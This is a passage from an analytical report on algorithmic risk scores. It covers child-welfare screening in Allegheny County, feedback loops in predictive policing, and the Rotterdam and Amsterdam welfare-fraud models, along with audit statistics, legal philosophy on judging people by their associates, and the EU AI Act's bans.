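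Access to the score didn't raise the number of investigations or shift them towards children with high scores. Staff seem to have become better at choosing which families to investigate on grounds other than the score. Later harm was lower than in the control group among children they decided not to investigate, and the share of investigated children in whom caseworkers discovered injuries rose by 5 percentage points from 6%. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to think about the new allegation, which the Colorado model didn't use as an input.

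The trial only weakly supports Allegheny's high-risk default, because it tested a voluntary aid and the benefit didn't come from sending investigators to the highest scorers. In the researchers' simulations, staff with the score would probably have outperformed a rule requiring investigation above a cut-off. A child with a long history may already have an open case, so another visit adds little.

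The findings on race are also more tentative than the county's review suggests. The review's table says the trial cut the Black–white gap in hospital visits for injury by 56%, a figure from a 2022 draft. In the version revised in February 2026, the reductions in health gaps are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an earlier, highly significant test result is attributed to a software error. The trial included only 170 Black children. Staff without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when staff had the tool, but some of the groups in that comparison had as few as 23 children.

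### England, Denmark and New York

Results in England were much less encouraging. In 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, tested models built from the records of four councils. None reached the average precision of 65% that the centre had set beforehand as its standard for success. When a model flagged a child as at risk, it was wrong about six times in ten on average. The models also missed about four in five of the children who were at risk.

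The Allegheny tool has somewhat higher precision and misses fewer than half of its targets, but at 48% it would probably have struggled to meet the English standard too. The two measures aren't identical, and the English models predicted different outcomes. The English models were also trained on individual councils' records, while the Colorado model was trained on about 500,000 cases, so lack of data could explain part of the difference.

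Denmark's Decision Support tool was meant to help caseworkers assess reports about children. Moreau Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara audited it in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024) and advised against its use. They found that the model had learned from data that gave away part of the answer, a flaw called information leakage that makes a model look better in tests than it will be on new cases. Its risk scores were also inconsistent, and it discriminated by age, so children in similar situations could get different scores because one was older. A caseworker who saw only the final score would have had trouble spotting these problems.

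The main complaint in New York City is secrecy. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported in 2025 that the city's child welfare agency scored families using an algorithm with 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood. The agency used the score to decide which open cases should get an additional review, which is a smaller step than opening an investigation. Families and their lawyers weren't told about the score, so they could hardly dispute it.

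### Unaided judgement and the families' case

As of 2026, Allegheny County says it still uses its child welfare scoring tool, and its 2024 review lists similar systems in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties. Oregon stopped using one in 2022 after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's state agency abandoned plans for another.

The developers' main argument is that staff do badly without a score. According to the county's review, before 2016 Allegheny's screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. That comparison is partly circular, because risk was defined by the model's own scores. Deaths and grave injuries are a better test. Between 2010 and 2014, screeners received 18 calls about children whom a parent later killed or gravely injured, and dismissed eight (44%). They dismissed the same share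 of all reported children in those years. Eighteen calls is a small sample, but it gives no sign that unaided staff could tell which children were in the greatest danger.

Many agencies use a paper checklist instead of a predictive model, and the checklist may not be much better. In a California comparison that the county cites, 74.9% of the children a predictive model put in the top risk group later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group chosen with the standard checklist.

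*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) describes discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most of their reactions were negative. Participants thought the tools extended the surveillance of families by an agency that punishes more than it helps, and that they would perpetuate racism. The county replies that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of shrinking racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about the child welfare system as a whole. This doesn't answer the objection of a parent who thinks the agency already investigates too many families like hers, even if the tools help it choose more accurately whom to investigate.

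The families' strongest objections are to the permanent inputs and the default. A mother can't undo her juvenile probation or change how old she was when her child was born, and the Colorado results suggest that staff can benefit from a score without a rule requiring them to investigate. The developers have a stronger argument when they ask what would replace the score, because a screener reading the same jail and welfare records may judge the mother just as harshly and less consistently. The county's public description of the tool doesn't help its case, because Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm", whereas the model predicts removal, a proxy for harm.

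Some participants in the discussion groups wanted the money spent on these models to go to families instead. The county's Hello Baby program is closer to that idea. It uses a predictive model to find the families with newborns who might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares this model with the screening tool and finds that Hello Baby's model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, while a false positive from the screening tool can contribute to separating a family unjustly.

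## What an audit can measure when the labels come from the system itself

Allegheny County tests its child welfare score against removals that usually begin with its own investigations, so the test partly measures how well the score predicts what the county will do. Tests of many other classifiers in this report have the same weakness. To find out how often a classifier is right, an auditor needs evidence that the classifier's users did not produce, and a very large amount of it if targets are rare.

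### Two random samples

To measure precision, an auditor picks flagged people at random and finds out the truth about each. To measure misses, the auditor does the same with people the classifier did not flag.

An auditor can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged people. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 people out of a million, and 50 of them are among the population's 100 targets. An auditor who checks 400 of the flagged people should find about 20 targets and could conclude that precision is roughly 3% to 7%.

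The other 50 targets are hidden among 999,000 people, or about one in 20,000. A check of 30,000 of those people would probably find one or two targets, but there is a 22% chance that it would find none. Under statisticians' "rule of three", if *n* random checks find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. (With an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) After 30,000 clean checks, the classifier could still be missing one person in 10,000, or about 100 targets, which is twice the real number. To find ten missed targets, an auditor would have to check about 200,000 people. If 1% of the population were targets, 2,000 checks would be enough.

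Auditors can save work by sampling high-scoring unflagged people at a higher rate and weighting the results to compensate. This helps if the missed targets are just below the threshold, but it won't help much with targets who look entirely ordinary, such as a lone attacker whose friends are all innocent.

The checks must also be independent of the classifier, and it is doubtful that the reported sample check of Lavender was. Complaints, such as the watchlist redress inquiries, cannot replace a random sample.

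### How labels mislead

Agencies often test a classifier on records they already hold. One problem is that these records show outcomes for only some people. A judge who releases a defendant on bail finds out whether he returns to court, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers had long known a similar problem as verification bias, which arises because doctors give the definitive test to only some patients.

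Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of them fail to return. The failure rate is 10% among those released, but for all 1,000 it could be anything from 7%, if every detained defendant would have come back, to 37%, if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that getting a single rate requires two conditions. Among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice must be unrelated to whether they would return, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. The first condition will often fail because judges see things that aren't in the file.

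Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, avoids part of this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict judge with similar cases releases 70. The algorithm selects the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention, and the researchers compare failures among the remaining 70 with failures among the strict judge's 70. They can do this because everyone in both groups was released, so the outcomes are known. But the method can't be used to assess the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained. It also needs many judges with comparable cases, so it can't be applied to a secret watchlist, which has no equivalent of the lenient judge.

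A second problem is that the label may record what an institution did. Suppose 10% of residents in each of two districts use illegal drugs, and police arrest a fifth of the users in the first district and a twentieth in the second. A person's address then doesn't help predict drug use, but arrests are four times as common in the first district. Adding addresses to the model would improve its results when tested against arrests but make it worse at finding drug users. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding data can make a risk score worse when the labels are biased, contrary to the common view that more data can't hurt.

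Testers can also treat earlier suspicion as truth, as SKYNET's analysts did when they took the selection of phones already under surveillance as a sign of success. If an agency suspects 1,000 people and 100 of them are targets, a model that reproduced the agency's list would get a perfect score on such a test, even though its precision would be 10%.

### Feedback loops

These errors can grow when a classifier's output becomes its next input. Suppose a police score flags Marcus, and officers begin to stop him. Each stop produces a record, which raises his score the next time the program runs. The officers also record that his neighbour Theo was with him. Theo's score goes up because of his contact with a flagged man, although he has done nothing new. When officers stop Theo, they write down the names of his friends.

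The first step has some support from Chicago, where people on the police list were more likely than similar people to have a recorded street contact. Evidence for a full loop comes mainly from models of places.

In *To Predict and Serve?*, Isaac and Lum (2016) studied PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen. They gave its algorithm police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the predictions with estimates of drug use based on public health data. Drug use was fairly even across racial groups, but the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, Science News reported. When the researchers added the crimes that patrols following the predictions would have discovered, the program's new predictions moved further from the estimates of drug use.

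The company told Mic that it did not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a good reason not to treat the study as a test of the product, but the company also concedes by it that the mechanism is real. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions the company had delivered. It analyzed more than 5.9 million delivered predictions itself and found persistent disparities by race and income. A feedback loop could produce that pattern, but so could real differences in crime.

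In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved how the loop works in a simple case. A town has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for incidents in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of that colour.

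If the districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting number of each colour, so the officer never learns that the districts have the same rate. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, she eventually visits only B.

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. The table applies the model to drug-use estimates for Oakland. I calculated the last column from Ensign and colleagues' formula.

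| Oakland's busiest area compared with | Its true share of drug incidents | Share of patrols, discovered crime only | Share of patrols, discovered and reported crime weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest area | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| A randomly chosen area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reported crime weakens the loop without removing it, but the remaining error here is only three to five percentage points. It could be larger in practice, because the formula assumes residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. The loop also persisted in simulations of PredPol itself when the data included many reports.

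In association scoring, whether flagging someone creates more links depends on where the links come from. The public rarely reports that two people were standing together, so links based on street stops or gang entries come mostly from police activity, as records of discovered crime do. Phone companies and banks record everyone's calls and payments regardless of suspicion, so a flag doesn't create more of those links, though it can still create more labelled suspects for them to lead to. Neither Oakland study modelled people's associates, so extending their findings to association scoring is an inference.

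In the Baltimore simulations of *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), police were spread less evenly across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, deleted crime records from parts of Chicago. Deleting them from areas where one ethnic group was the majority generally made the model predict too little crime for that group, except in Asian-majority areas. However, they counted a predicted crime as an error when police had recorded none, so their measure of error also depends on police records.

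Ensign and colleagues propose that the program discard a share of the incidents police discover in each district, equal to the share of time they spend there. If police spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in another, the program would discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. In their simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true rates. A police force could do the same for individuals only if it knew how likely its officers had been to stop each person. Random checks are easier and also provide the samples an audit needs.

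### Rotterdam's risk score

Welfare fraud is common enough to measure with small samples. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators counted toothbrushes in the homes of others.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, worked with *WIRED* to reconstruct the score after sending more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a trained model. The city refused to release the training data and sent summary charts, but the code behind the charts contained the individual records. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

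The journalists had the model, so they could experiment on it. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Most of the 315 inputs described the recipients themselves, but sharing a home with roommates also raised the score, so the model partly scored people by their associations.

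This method shows what a model does with an input. The city withheld the labels saying who had broken the rules, so Lighthouse Reports could not use it to check whether the model was right or compare error rates for men and women.

Rotterdam's own documents supply some of the missing information. The city had investigated some recipients at random, and about 21% of them had broken a rule, often by mistake. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that refers to precision, about 315 of every 1,000 people selected by the model would have broken a rule, compared with 210 of every 1,000 chosen at random, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1.7. The model was a weak basis for searching people's homes, though an outside expert's description of it as "essentially random guessing" is a little harsh.

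The training data also have selective labels. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, because many had come to the city's attention through tips or through investigations of particular groups. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

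Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, none of them gender, nationality or age, to decide whose application needed investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and then tested it in stages:

1. It ran the model on recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.
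2. It measured the errors of its human caseworkers in the same way.
3. It adjusted the training data to reduce the bias it had found.
4. It tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

The second step, comparing the model's errors with those of caseworkers, is unusual and valuable. The first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, whereas caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without the comparison, the city would have known about the model's bias but not the caseworkers'.

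Lighthouse Reports got results for each group by designing tests that the city ran on its own data, so applicants' records stayed private. The table shows the results for the first model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |

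Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three measures and better on one. The city chose to equalise the last measure, which widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% of each group deserved investigation and the error rates stayed the same, about nine flags in ten would be wrong, and non-Dutch applicants would now have a slightly higher share of wrong flags too.

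The live trial didn't go that badly, perhaps because more than 7% of applications had something wrong with them. But the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed. The bias had also reversed, so that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, though that could be chance. For instance, if the model wrongly flagged 44 of 800 women and 36 of 800 men, the gap would be 22% and well within ordinary variation.

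*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of the journalists' story, says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports' description of its method says the model replaced the caseworkers. The difference matters because only the first design would have shown what the model missed.

Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023 after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The welfare recipients' council had opposed it from early on, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The test was still a good one because it gave the city a reason to stop after three months instead of several years.

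### Who can carry out an audit

Outsiders usually get only part of the evidence. Inspectors general can demand internal records, as Chicago's did for the police risk scores. Data protection authorities can order changes, and Britain's forced the removal of names from the Gangs Matrix. Courts can make a company explain one person's score, but a single case can't establish an error rate. According to a story republished by the Pulitzer Center, auditors backed by the Dutch government found that Rotterdam's residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and the city paused the model in 2021. Journalists depend on the information officials release, sometimes by accident.

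None of these bodies can easily investigate thousands of unflagged people at random, and doing so would be intrusive. The agency has to include such samples in its own work and let someone else check the results.

### The Homeland Security AI inventory

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of the ways they use AI. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory is a useful test of official disclosure because the department runs border screening and immigration enforcement. In February, GAO found that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. An inventory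 can contain all the required information and still be uninformative. For example, in its entry for Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration officers use, the department states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gives no results from the monitoring.

DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) covers only unclassified, non-sensitive uses, which could exclude much of the scoring of suspected terrorists. EconoTimes also reports that an inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal list that the department had left off its public one without formal justification.

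Other systems are in a category with fewer safeguards. Federal policy requires testing, monitoring and a way to appeal for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that this wording lets DHS exempt a tool whenever an officer makes the final decision. One such tool is ELITE, which finds addresses for immigration officers. DHS says officers review and validate its leads. They may well do so, but Allegheny's screeners often failed to correct scores that were too high, so human review is a poor reason to skip testing.

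Inventory entries can also lose information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its description of the safeguards. Wilkinson's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses.

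The July update also retired the Hurricane Score, which immigration officials had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Officials could have tested this score more easily than most, at least for people they did not detain, by publishing how many at each level later absconded.

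## Whether people may be judged by their associates even when the score is accurate

Suppose an independent audit finds that a link-based score is right nine times out of ten. Someone it flags could still object that her friends' conduct is no reason to do anything to her. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. An institution should impose a burden on a person only because of evidence about that person.
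2. Facts about a person's associates are not evidence about that person.
3. So no institution should impose a burden on anyone because of facts about their associates, however accurate the score.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. A burden here could be anything from a lower credit limit to a prison sentence, and premise 1 is much more plausible for some burdens than for others.

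### The rodeo and the bus

Premise 1 gets its main support from two puzzles about legal proof. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not. Yet it seems plainly unjust to make him pay. The organisers could also win the same case against every other spectator, and so collect the fee again from the 499 who had already paid. Cohen concluded that the standard of proof can't be a mathematical probability.

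The other puzzle comes from a real accident. At about one in the morning on 6 January 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. The state's highest court held that this was too little evidence to put before a jury, even if the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her.

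*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a case in which a bus causes harm in an area where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. Courts typically won't hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they will accept a witness who recognised the bus as one of the company's and is about 70% reliable. The risk of error is assumed to be the same either way, so accuracy can't explain the difference.

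These cases concern verdicts, and people accept statistics much more readily elsewhere. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) that most people accept car insurance rates based on group averages. Even courts sometimes use statistics to assign liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, couldn't show which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share.

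The same approach would solve the rodeo problem. If each spectator paid 50.1% of the fee, the organisers would collect 501 fees, exactly what they were owed. But hardly anyone would sentence a defendant to seven years in prison because there was a 70% chance he had committed a crime that carries a ten-year sentence. Premise 1 is plausible for punishment and blame but weak for prices.

### What a witness adds

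Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggested that market shares lack a causal connection to the event. In her example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where Red Cab runs six out of every ten cabs. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why he thinks so. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help to explain why one of them crashed. If a red cab whose driver seemed drunk had also hit a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's market share, by contrast, explains nothing about the accident.

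Thomson thought this mattered because of luck. Suppose Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man, Tice with 95 pellets and Simonson with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that Tice fired it is 95%. But if a jury convicts Tice of murder on that basis and the verdict is true, that is "just luck" for the jury. Thomson sympathised with people who want jurors to have facts that, as far as they can tell, guarantee the defendant's guilt.

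*Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (Blome-Tillmann 2015) gives a counterexample to the causal account. Hannah climbs the fence at a rodeo, and people in the queue copy her, so that 700 of the 1,000 spectators get in without paying. The organisers then pick her at random and sue her with no evidence except that figure. Her own conduct caused the statistic, so the causal account seems to count the figure as individual evidence against her, yet the case against her looks no better than the case against anyone else.

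Blome-Tillmann also objects that guilt can't cause the evidence against an innocent person, so the causal account implies that any court that convicts an innocent person is at fault. This objection is less convincing against Thomson, because she requires jurors to be sufficiently sure that they have a guarantee, and they can be sure of that and still be wrong.

Enoch and his co-authors explain the difference through sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who believes her lottery ticket lost because the odds were a million to one would have believed the same if it had won. Someone who read the results in a newspaper would not have believed it lost if it had won, even if the chance of a misprint made her just as likely to be wrong overall. Similarly, if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not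 have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

Blome-Tillmann also has a counterexample here. Sarah is walking to a pub to watch a match when she sees people climbing into the stadium, and she joins them. A court finds her liable because a camera photographed her inside and 70% of the crowd hadn't paid. If she hadn't climbed in, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief is therefore sensitive, although its evidence is the usual bare statistic. Enoch and colleagues claim only that sensitivity matches the distinction in central cases, which makes the objection less serious but doesn't fully answer it.

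"Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" also discusses why a court should care about sensitivity, meaning whether its evidence would have been different had the defendant been innocent. Parents choosing a legal system for their children would be foolish to prefer one whose verdicts more often amounted to knowledge, in the philosophers' sense, but that convicted more innocent people. The paper's own defence of the law's caution is based on incentives. If a court will convict John because 98% of the crowd didn't pay, he gains nothing by buying a ticket.

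A serious problem with association scoring is that it can weaken people's reason to behave well. If a brother's criminal record is enough to put a man on a list, he can't keep himself off it by obeying the law. A score that also uses his own conduct gives him some reason to behave well, but that reason weakens as the score gives more weight to his brother's record.

### Whether friends' conduct is evidence about a person

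Premise 2 is false if evidence means anything that should change a probability. Bank clients who had exchanged money with a defaulter, for example, were far more likely than other clients to default. Anyone defending the premise has to say that proper evidence must be about the individual, and that such facts are about a group.

Schauer argues that all evidence relies on generalising from a class. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter for his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he imagines that Betty Smith had a blind passenger who testified that the vehicle sounded like a bus. We would believe him because most vehicles that sound like that are buses. Eyesight also relies on past experience, though sighted people rarely notice. He adds that a court would probably let a jury hear a witness who had lost her glasses and glimpsed the bus company's name from 300 feet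 away in fog, even if her testimony was weaker evidence than an 80% market share.

Thomson can accept most of this. She argues that statistics may help us judge how far to trust a causal explanation without every statistic being part of one. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, also concede that no evidence picks out one person by itself. Their test is whether the evidence connects a defendant to a particular crime at a particular time and place. If all we know is that young men commit more burglaries than other people, the fact that a defendant is a young man is only profiling evidence, but it becomes case-specific if a witness saw a young man running from the burglary in question.

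A link between two people can be part of a general profile or evidence about a specific crime. If a man's cousin is a burglar, that is part of the man's profile, but a call between the two of them ten minutes before a burglary triggered an alarm is evidence about that burglary.

Di Bello and colleagues go too far when they argue that a profile is no evidence that someone committed a particular crime. In their own example, people with earlier convictions make up 1% of the population, about 74% of all burglars, and 40% of those who burgle wealthy areas by day. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 74 for burglaries in general and 40 for these daytime burglaries, which is still very high. A general statistic can mislead about a particular crime, so investigators should look for one that fits the crime better and be less confident if they can't find it.

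The distinction also does little to help most people affected by association scores. A lender asks whether an applicant will default at all, and watchlist officials ask whether someone intends any act of terrorism. Di Bello and colleagues expect less resistance to profiles when the question is this general, as when a judge deciding bail considers whether a defendant will commit any new offence.

### Relatives, friends and the cost of avoiding them

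If associations are evidence, an objection to using them must show why they are worse than other evidence of equal strength. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, argues that the right to be treated as an individual entitles people to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the rule of law. On this view, people should be able to foresee which facts will count against them and choose to avoid them. A brother's record fails this test because people don't choose their brothers. A friend's record also fails if the friend defaulted on a loan years after the friendship began.

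A friend's record may be no fairer an input than a brother's, even though people can end friendships. Ending one to protect a score means losing something valuable, although neither friend has done anything wrong by staying in touch. The harm could be greatest for people leaving a gang or recovering from bankruptcy, because they need friends with clean records and the score would penalise those friends for standing by them.

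An audit of precision would miss the harm to people who give up an association for fear of being flagged. Suppose an agency flags two people at a mosque because a suspect prays there, and 100 other worshippers stop attending to be safe. The audit would find at most two false positives, and the 100 would appear in its figures as people the agency was right not to flag.

The US Supreme Court recognised a similar harm in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights organisation's membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats, and the Court thought disclosure would discourage others from joining. People who suspected that a secret score existed might also avoid each other, even though the score wouldn't expose them publicly.

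Past injustice may be another reason for caution. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare cameras spread evenly across a city with a program that predicts crime from the locations of past crimes. They ask whether each kind of evidence would still be informative in a society without the injustices behind today's crime patterns. Cameras would still record crimes, but the locations of past crimes would predict much less if segregation and lack of investment had not concentrated crime in some neighbourhoods. They therefore want more caution before the police act punitively on the predictions.

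By this test, a joint mortgage is a sound input to a credit score, because shared debt would create shared risk in any society. Arrest networks are harder to assess. Segregation affects who knows whom and whom the police arrest together. Some friends would still commit crimes together in a just society, but nobody knows how many.

### Being treated as an individual

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish political philosopher, holds that you treat someone as an individual if you take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not. The Dutch tax office failed this standard because it judged families by their childminding agency before looking at their own records. The standard also counts against an algorithm that lets labels on distant contacts override good evidence about the person.

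Treating someone as an individual doesn't rule out considering facts about their friends. If those facts are relevant and easy to get, ignoring them would be a failure to treat the person as an individual. A person who complains that a lender looked at her friends could be told that it should have looked at more of them. The standard would support surveillance if it weren't limited to information that is reasonably available.

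*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) also accepts generalisation, but bases the requirement to treat people as individuals on respect for autonomy. Roughly, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has chosen to live, and must not treat her as incapable of choosing differently. American Express would fail this test if it let other shoppers' debts outweigh Kevin Johnson's own record of paying on time. It might pass if it gave his record proper weight and made only a small adjustment for where he shopped.

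Eidelson's approach fits the complaint about being judged by one's associates better than Lippert-Rasmussen's because it gives special weight to a person's own choices. Friendship is a choice, so it is a more acceptable input than kinship. But people often stay friends out of loyalty, so a lender who treats a friendship as a sign of similar conduct may misunderstand the choice.

### The same error rate from a witness and a score

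Thieves empty a warehouse, and the police suspect Pavel. In one version of the case, a witness says she saw him there. In the other, there is no witness, and the police suspect him because of a score based on his phone contacts, several of whom belong to a burglary ring. Assume that in both versions, the probability that he took part is 90%, given everything the police know.

| Test | Witness | Link-based score |
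|---|---|---|
| Causal connection | Passes, because his presence would explain what she saw | Passes if his friends would have drawn him into the burglary, fails if he merely resembles them |
| Sensitivity | Passes, because she would probably not have named him if he had stayed at home | Fails, because he would have had the same contacts |
| Incentives | He can protect himself by staying at home | He can protect himself only by changing his friends |
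| Case-specific evidence | Passes | Fails, unless the calls were about this burglary |
| All relevant information | Passes | Passes |
| Respect for autonomy | Passes | Passes only if the police also weigh how he has lived |
| Avoidable predictors | Passes | Passes only if he chose these contacts and could have foreseen that they would count |

Schauer's argument would apply equally to both versions, since both rest on generalisations with the same error rate. Thomson's account is easier to reconcile with the score than it first appears. A drunken party counts as evidence against Red Cab because it would help to cause a crash, and friends who recruit each other into burglary could similarly help to cause a burglary. Whether the score passes her test therefore depends on how far friends lead each other into crime and how far people already inclined to crime become friends, which is a question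 for criminologists.

I would not convict Pavel on the score alone, mainly because of the incentives and because its mistakes would keep affecting the same people. A mistaken witness will probably not name him again after the next burglary, but the score will probably flag him again because he will still have the same friends. An innocent man could face suspicion for years, even if the score is correct for 90% of the people it flags.

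However, the score would be a good reason to open an inquiry and check whether Pavel was somewhere else on Friday night, and the check would do him little harm if he was.

### *Ybarra* and *Scales*

American courts have dealt with associations mostly in cases about searches, arrests and convictions. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also searched the customers, and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court held that "mere propinquity to others independently suspected of criminal activity" did not give the police probable cause to search him. The search was unlawful even though Ybarra was carrying heroin, because the police had no reason to suspect him in particular before they searched him.

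Proximity can be enough to justify an arrest when the connection is closer. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom would say whose it was. The Court unanimously allowed the arrest of all three. It reasoned that people travelling together in a small car are more likely than customers in a tavern to be in a common enterprise. If only one of the men had been involved and nothing distinguished them, the probability for each would have been a third. The Court was judging how much the association revealed, so the two cases don't ban the use of associations.

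Membership alone isn't enough for a criminal conviction in the United States. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a law against belonging to an organisation that advocated the violent overthrow of the government. It held that the law applied only to active members who knew of the organisation's illegal aims and intended to further them, because in American law "guilt is personal". It still upheld the conviction of Junius Scales, a Communist Party official, by five votes to four. Under this ruling, the government can still use membership as part of a case.

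These rules help people less when an agency burdens them without searching, arresting or prosecuting them. For example, courts have been slower to protect travellers on watchlists.

### The EU's bans on social scoring and crime prediction

The EU's AI Act regulates some scores directly. Two relevant bans have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on them that month.

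The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to harmful treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The guidelines confirm that the ban covers companies as well as public bodies. A landlord who rejected tenants because of their friends' social media posts could well violate it. A bank that considered a joint borrower's missed payments probably wouldn't, because the data and the decision both concern credit.

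The other ban covers AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, and gives nationality, place of residence, number of children and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough for such a prediction. A police score based only on a man's relatives would very likely be illegal.

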